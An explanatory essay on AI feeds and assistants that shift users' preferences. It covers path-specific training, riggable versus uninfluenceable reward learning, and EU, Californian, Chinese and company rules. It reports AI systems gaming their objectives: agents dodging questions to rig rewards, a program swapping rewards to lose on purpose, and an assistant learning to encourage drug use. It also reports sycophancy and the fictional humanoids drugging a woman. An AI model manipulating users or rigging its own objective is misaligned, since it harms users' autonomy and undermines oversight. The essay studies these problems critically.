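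To calculate this, the designer chooses a default behaviour for the system and estimates what the delicate part would be like if the system followed it. The designer then scores each action as though the delicate part were in that condition. The default could be a policy the designer trusts, or a rule for how people usually change. In the crudest version, the designer assumes the person will stay as she is now.

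The paper illustrates the idea with a robot rewarded for reaching an ice cream before it melts. The robot earns 10 points for taking a short path and 1 point for taking a long one, but a person is blocking the short path. An ordinary robot pushes him into the river to collect the 10 points. If his position is treated as delicate, the robot scores the short path as though he were still standing on it, so pushing him gains nothing and the robot takes the long path. But if he falls into the river by himself, the robot takes the short path, because it now plans from his new position.

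For Joan's feed, the delicate part is what she wants. The feed scores ten quarrels as though she had stayed in N, where each scores 0.3, so they total 3.0 against 5.0 for varied items. It therefore shows her varied items and doesn't push her towards quarrels. If a friend gets her interested in quarrels, the feed will start to offer them, whereas a feed tied to her original tastes would not.

That flexibility creates a loophole. A feed that sometimes tries items at random will eventually show Joan a quarrel. In this version, it will then take her new taste as given and keep catering to it. The paper describes this kind of adaptation as desirable in many cases, and it seems harmless enough in the robot's case once the man is in the river. But Joan ends up with the same new taste as she would if the feed had set out to change her.

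The method also doesn't prevent changes that happen as a by-product. With quarrels at 0.55, the feed would show them even to a Joan who couldn't change, so it shows them to the real Joan without needing any credit for changing her, and she still ends up in C. Removing the incentive protects people only if what they want is "stable", which in this paper means unlikely to be harmed by actions that aren't aimed at it. The paper compares a stable state to a puzzle box, which opens easily when pressed the right way in the right places but survives being used as a mallet.

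Krueger and colleagues had built a simulated news site where readers grow more interested in whatever they see. On that site, path-specific training slowed the drift in readers' interests, with no meaningful loss of accuracy and less than 15% more training time. It didn't stop the drift, and even random recommendations caused some. It worked better than context swapping, the earlier remedy, which slowed the drift at first but led to more of it by the end. The system could still earn credit for making readers loyal, because the researchers had decided that loyalty wasn't delicate.

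### The missing arrow

Path-specific training depends on a correct causal model, which a company can't get from experiments alone. To score a second quarrel, the designer needs to know how Joan would respond if she had already seen one quarrel but still had the tastes of someone who hadn't, and no experiment can put her in that state. *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* cites a general result that effects of this kind can't be measured over more than one step without further assumptions, although a programmer can calculate them in a simulation.

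The euphoride example shows how much can depend on one arrow in the designer's diagram. If the designer treats Ruth's mind as delicate, the humanoids get no credit for the contentment they produce by altering it, so they lose that reason to give her the drug. But they also claim that the drug lengthens life, which is plainly part of guarding people from harm. It is supposed to do this by removing stress and worry, so this benefit also depends on altering Ruth's mind, and they should get no credit for it either. A designer who didn't know this might draw an arrow straight from the drug to the lifespan. The humanoids would then have a strong reason to give Ruth euphoride, and the loss of her memory would be a side effect.

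Even with the right diagram, they would have closed the observatory. Path-specific training would have let Ruth keep her memory, but she would have been unhappy and without her work. That is better than the toy room, but it isn't what she would have asked for.

### Learning that the learner can't steer

So far, the designer has supplied the objective. A system could instead learn its objective from people while acting on it, and so could influence what it learns. *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) describes when a system can do this.

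Their main example is a child who will become a banker or a doctor, depending on what a parent advises. Banking earns 10 points and medicine 1. If the mother would say "banker" and the father "doctor", the child can get the easier career, banking, by asking the mother. The researchers call such a learning process "riggable", because the learner's behaviour affects, on average, which objective it ends up with.

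In a small simulated grid, an agent can ask a parent whether to go into banking or medicine, then walk to a pile of money or a stethoscope. Each move lowers its score by 0.1. In one version, both parents would say "doctor", and the agent has this information from the start, but until it asks, its objective counts banking and medicine equally. It learns to avoid both parents and take the money. It scores 4.9 under that objective, but −0.1 under the one its parents would have given it. An agent that had to follow the mother's answer whether or not it asked would go straight to the stethoscope and score 0.9.

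A feed that had to follow Joan's stated wishes could fail in the same way if it could decide when to ask for them. It would score higher by asking after she had changed, or by not asking. The humanoid also avoided an inconvenient answer when it told Claypool that no request from Ruth was necessary.

Preventing the learner from shifting the average of its possible reward functions doesn't remove the incentive to influence them. Suppose a coin toss decides whether a chess program plays white or black, and the program normally earns a point for winning with its own colour. Before the toss, it can swap the rewards so that it earns a point when the other side wins. With or without the swap, it has an even chance of being rewarded for a white victory, so the average stays the same and the process isn't riggable. But the program will make the swap, since losing on purpose is much easier than winning.

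Armstrong and colleagues therefore propose a stricter condition, which they call "uninfluenceable". The correct objective must depend only on facts about the world that the learner's actions can't alter. If *R* is a possible objective, *h* is everything the learner has done and seen, and *μ* is a possible world, the condition is

P(*R* | *h*) = Σ P(*R* | *μ*) × P(*μ* | *h*), added up over all possible worlds.

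The first factor on the right is the probability that an objective is correct in a given world, and it doesn't depend on the learner's history. The second is the probability that this world is the real one, given the history. The learner can find out more about which world it is in, but it can't change which objective is correct there. If both parents are certain to agree, the child is in this position, and asking either of them only reveals the answer.

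The instruction "do what someone wrote in this envelope an hour ago" is uninfluenceable, but "do what will be in this envelope in an hour" is not, because the system can write the note itself. The researchers fix the second instruction by changing it to "do what someone would have written in an hour if we had never switched you on". The system can still write a note, but the note is no longer evidence of what its objective is.

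For Joan, the repaired instruction would be to serve the preferences she would have had without the feed. In the grid, the equivalent agent always follows the mother's answer. When each parent was equally likely to say either career, this agent earned an average of 5.0. The ordinary agent asked the father because he was closer, and earned 2.45 by the mother's standard. The researchers could specify what the mother would have said, but a company would have to estimate what Joan would have wanted, perhaps with a model like Carroll and colleagues'.

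An objective of this kind would have protected Ruth. If the humanoids had never come, she would presumably have gone on working at the observatory, and that Ruth wouldn't have wanted the drug. The case of her planet as a whole is less clear, because it was preparing for war. If everyone would have died without the humanoids, the objective would have no later wishes to serve.

An uninfluenceable objective can still be a bad one. The humanoids' Prime Directive was fixed from the start, and they changed people to fit it without needing to rig the directive itself. Armstrong and colleagues point out that a learning process people can modify while it is running is almost certainly riggable, so designers who want to rule out influence have to work out a great deal in advance, including what counts as "asking" and who counts as a "parent". Leaving room for later corrections gives the system a reason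 to influence the people who make them. The Prime Directive's inventor had left no room for corrections such as the one the rebels travelled to Wing IV to make.

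## What do laws, company rules and users' own choices add?

Most laws on feeds and assistants deal with deception, compulsive use or serious harm. A system that slowly changes what people want, and leaves them content, could comply with nearly all of these laws. Some company rules cover more than the law does. Users can also steer a feed, but only if they still want something different from what it offers.

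### The EU's ban on manipulation

Since February 2025, Article 5(1)(a) of the EU's AI Act has banned AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's behaviour in a way that causes significant harm. Companies that break the ban risk fines of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The *EU Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices Established by the AI Act* explain how the Commission interprets the ban, but the Court of Justice of the European Union has the final say on what it means.

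The ban applies only when four conditions are all met: someone markets, deploys or uses an AI system; the system uses one of the three kinds of technique; the technique appreciably impairs people's ability to make an informed decision, so that they make one they otherwise wouldn't have; and that decision causes significant harm or is reasonably likely to.

Manipulation can be prohibited even if nobody intends it. The Commission gives the example of a system that learns manipulative techniques because they "game" reinforcement learning from human feedback, much as Williams and colleagues' assistant learned to encourage drug use. But the Commission exempts manipulation that is "merely incidental" if the provider has taken appropriate precautions against harm. This exemption might cover a myopic feed that changes people as a by-product.

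Joan's feed shows her celebrity quarrels openly and tells her nothing false. The Commission treats personalised recommendations as lawful persuasion if they rest on transparent algorithms and on users' preferences and controls. But it also counts a technique as subliminal if people are unaware of its effect on how they form values and opinions, and says an informed decision requires knowing how the system may affect one's behaviour. Joan doesn't know that watching quarrels will give her a taste for them. A regulator could therefore argue that the ban covers her feed, though the Commission wants the ban interpreted narrowly because the fines are high.

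The Commission allows for changes that people choose. A language course may even use subliminal techniques if it does so openly and the learner freely agrees.

### Harm to someone who has no complaint

Significant harm is the hardest condition to meet in Joan's case. The Commission lists physical, psychological, financial and economic harm. Harm can qualify even if it builds up slowly and unnoticed, as psychological damage may, and lasting or irreversible harm usually counts as significant. One of the Commission's examples is a companion app that uses emotional cues to influence users' feelings, dispositions and opinions until they depend on it. But the significant harm in that example is something like suicidal behaviour. A change in what someone wants isn't on the list, and losing interest in her garden has made Joan neither ill nor poorer.

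Ruth's case would be easier to prove because she struggles to remember her husband's name, which a doctor could confirm. The Commission looks for "objective and observable effects", so her contentment would be no defence. But a doctor would find much less evidence if a milder euphoride had left her memory alone and removed only her wish to work.

A regulator would also have to show a link between the system and the harm, but the link only has to be plausible and the harm need not have happened yet. The Commission excludes harm from outside causes that the provider couldn't reasonably foresee or control, such as events in a user's private life. A company could suggest, for example, that Joan gave up gardening because her knees hurt. To answer that, a regulator would want to compare her with similar people who had a different feed, but the company holds most of the records.

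National authorities can investigate on their own initiative or after a complaint. Someone who is pleased with how a system has changed her has no reason to complain, so an investigation would depend on an authority starting one itself or on a relative noticing the change and complaining.

The law gives more protection to people who are vulnerable because of their age, disability or social or economic situation. Article 5(1)(b) bans AI systems that exploit these vulnerabilities, and it doesn't require proof that the system impaired an informed decision. The Commission warns that services designed to keep children dependent could help shape their values and beliefs, which comes close to describing a preference shift. A regulator must still show that the system caused significant harm or was reasonably likely to.

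### Feeds with an off switch

The EU's Digital Services Act instead requires very large platforms to offer at least one version of each feed or other recommender system that doesn't use profiling, the automated analysis of a person's data to predict things such as her interests. Joan can choose this version without proving that the other one harmed her. Choosing it early would protect her best, because people who switch off an algorithm may still follow the accounts it led them to.

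The Commission has also begun to use the Act against features that encourage heavy use. In July 2026 it reached a preliminary finding that infinite scrolling, autoplay, notifications and personalised recommendations on Facebook and Instagram may break the rules, according to Fakti.bg's *EU proposes measures to tackle dependence on social media*.

On 11 November 2026 the European Commission proposed a Digital Fairness Act, which would ban manipulative interfaces and let users turn off addictive features such as endless scrolling. Fernandes and Palumbo (2026) point out in *From Buzzword to Legal Category* that this proposal and the KIDS Act, a September proposal on minors, are the first EU legislative texts to use the term "addictive design" in their operative provisions. The rules would extend to AI chatbots that prompt people to keep talking to them, according to *Evropský návrh chce omezit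 praktiky nutící uživatele trávit na internetu více času* on the Czech site volny.centrum.cz.

Two parts of the proposal would make slow influence easier to regulate. First, continuing to use a service would explicitly count as a "transactional decision", a term consumer law has mostly applied to choices such as buying something. Sibony, Esposito and colleagues (2026) note in *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection* that this writes an existing interpretation into the law. Second, breaking the rules on addictive features would automatically count as unfair. According to National Law Review's *The Digital Fairness Act*, an authority would not have to show that the feature was likely to distort an average consumer's decision. It could therefore act against endless scroll without asking whether users were happy with it.

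The proposal still deals more with how long people stay than with what they come to want. A feed without autoplay or endless scrolling could narrow Joan's tastes just as far, only more slowly. *The EU Promises Digital Fairness* (Domínguez de Olazábal, 2026) reports the Commission's estimate that its measures would prevent €13.7 billion of consumer detriment a year, including the value of lost time. But once the feed had changed her tastes, Joan wouldn't consider an evening of quarrels lost time.

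The main political dispute is about who has to act. The Brussels Times' *European Commission to better protect consumers from online scams* quotes the Belgian MEP Kathleen Van Brempt, who objects that an off switch puts all the responsibility on users even though the apps' design undermines their ability to choose. Her Social Democratic group wants recommendations to be non-personalised by default and addictive features to stay off until a user explicitly consents. None of these measures is binding as of December 2026. Parliament and the member states have yet to take positions, and EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026) gives the proposed starting date as 12 months after the law enters into force.

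### Companion chatbots in California and China

California's companion-chatbot law, SB 243, took effect in January 2026. Operators must tell users that they are talking to an AI if a reasonable person might think otherwise, and must have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts. They must also remind users they know to be minors to take a break at least every three hours. These duties address deception and acute danger. An earlier version of the bill would have restricted rewards at unpredictable intervals, which can make a service habit-forming, but legislators removed that restriction. People can sue under the law only if they have suffered an injury, so a contented user would again have little basis for a lawsuit.

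China's rules on human-like AI services, in effect since 15 July 2026, began with a draft that addressed the problem more directly. In December 2025 the country's internet regulator proposed banning providers from making it a design goal to replace users' social contact, control their psychology or induce dependence. That wording would cover a companion deliberately built to make people need it, even if they enjoyed needing it. It fits less well when a system learns to create dependence because training rewards it, without any designer having that goal. The EU's ban explicitly includes that case.

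The Chinese draft also required providers to assess users' emotions and degree of dependence, and to intervene when someone showed extreme emotion or addiction. A provider can hardly notice a slow change in users without watching for it. But the humanoids discovered Ruth's unhappiness by watching her at night, and a company that measures dependence to reduce it also has the information it would need to increase it.

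### What OpenAI and Anthropic promise

Developers have their own rules for how assistants should treat users. In its Model Spec, OpenAI tells its models not to flatter people and never to steer them to serve the model's own agenda. In October 2025 it added a section on respecting users' ties to other people, to discourage isolation and emotional reliance on the assistant.

The January 2026 version of Anthropic's constitution for Claude deals with engagement more directly. Anthropic wants Claude to be engaging only in the way that a trusted person who cares about us is, so that people come back because they benefit, not because they feel compelled to. Anthropic accepts reliance that a person would endorse on reflection, and treats any influence that Claude wouldn't be comfortable disclosing as a sign that something has gone wrong.

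Both companies therefore disapprove of dependence even when the user enjoys it, a case most of the laws don't cover. Anthropic's reflection test has a familiar weakness, because someone whose values have changed will reflect with the new ones. Its disclosure test is stronger, because an assistant that had spent months making Joan need its praise would have something awkward to disclose even if she was grateful.

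These documents describe how the companies want their models to behave, but the models may behave differently. OpenAI's Model Spec already included a warning against sycophancy in February 2025, two months before the company released an update that made GPT-4o flatter users. Sharma and colleagues studied conversations with Claude from December 2025 or earlier, so we can't tell from them whether the January constitution made a difference. Users can't enforce either document, and each company can rewrite its own.

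### Training a feed on purpose

Users can also try to change what a feed learns about them. Many platforms have a button for rejecting an item, but it may have little effect. When Mozilla tested YouTube's controls in 2022, the "not interested" button prevented only about 11% of unwanted recommendations, while blocking a channel prevented 43%. Users can instead consider what the feed will infer from each choice before they make it. Some already do this, according to studies cited in *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences*.

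That paper's model shows how much foresight the method requires. It splits a user into a deliberate part, which decides whether to open an item, and an impulsive part, which decides how long she stays. Suppose Joan, before her tastes change, gets 10 points of real value from a gardening video and 9 from a quarrel. She watches gardening for 10 minutes and quarrels for 20, so an algorithm that maximises viewing time favours quarrels. She knows what each is worth to her, but she can't control how long she watches a quarrel once she has opened it.

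If people like her are too few to affect what the algorithm shows by default, she has to refuse the first quarrel. She loses 9 points now and gains 1 point on every later item, when the algorithm shows her gardening instead. Refusing is worthwhile only if she looks more than ten items ahead. In general, if the better item is worth *b* and the tempting one *a*, she must look more than *b*/(*b* − *a*) items ahead.

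The model then adds a button that takes a little effort to press and only signals disinterest. Joan can now press the button and open just under half of the quarrels instead of refusing them all. This brings the algorithm's estimate of viewing time per quarrel slightly below the 10 minutes for gardening. If pressing the button loses her half a point, she needs a shorter horizon than she would without it.

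| Value of a quarrel (gardening is worth 10) | Items she must look ahead without the button | With the button |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 2.5 | 1.9 |
| 9 | 10 | 6 |
| 9.9 | 100 | 55.5 |

Steering takes the most foresight when the two kinds of video are almost equally good, which is also when Joan loses least by watching the wrong one. But small losses add up over years, and few people think a hundred videos ahead when they open an app. The button helps in every row. However, a platform that earns money from viewing time has a reason not to build a good one, because users who succeed with it watch less.

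The model favors Joan in some ways. It assumes she knows exactly what each item is worth to her and the algorithm correctly works out her strategy. It also keeps her interests fixed throughout a session, which leaves out the possibility that the quarrels she does open will change her.

### When the preferences have already shifted

Suppose the quarrels have changed Joan so that she now values them more than gardening. In the model, she has joined the users whose interests match the algorithm's, so she has nothing to steer away from. If she used the button at all, she would use it to remove the remaining gardening videos. The DSA's option of a feed without profiling is still in her settings, but she has no reason to look for it.

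A control is more useful to someone who has acquired a taste and wishes she hadn't. Ashton and Franklin call this a guilty pleasure, and argue that people's views about their preferences tend to be more stable than the preferences themselves. If Joan regretted her taste for quarrels, she could press the button, switch feeds or ask a friend to set a limit for her. Many people who complain about their scrolling are probably in this position, so controls could help them even after their preferences have shifted.

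Ashton and Franklin also suggest that a recommender show people what it has inferred about their tastes, with examples from what they have watched. If it had inferred that someone loved 1970s musicals, she could correct it, and it would treat her recent viewing as an anomaly. A company could also tell Joan how her viewing has changed, for example that a year ago she mostly watched gardening and now hardly ever does. This might startle her into changing what she watches, or she might remember gardening as rather dull and go back to the quarrels.

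Protection that users don't have to ask for would reach more people like Joan. If feeds were non-personalised by default, as the Social Democrats in the European Parliament want, she would see a broader mix whether or not she missed having one. But under their proposal, she could still turn the personalised feed back on by giving explicit consent.
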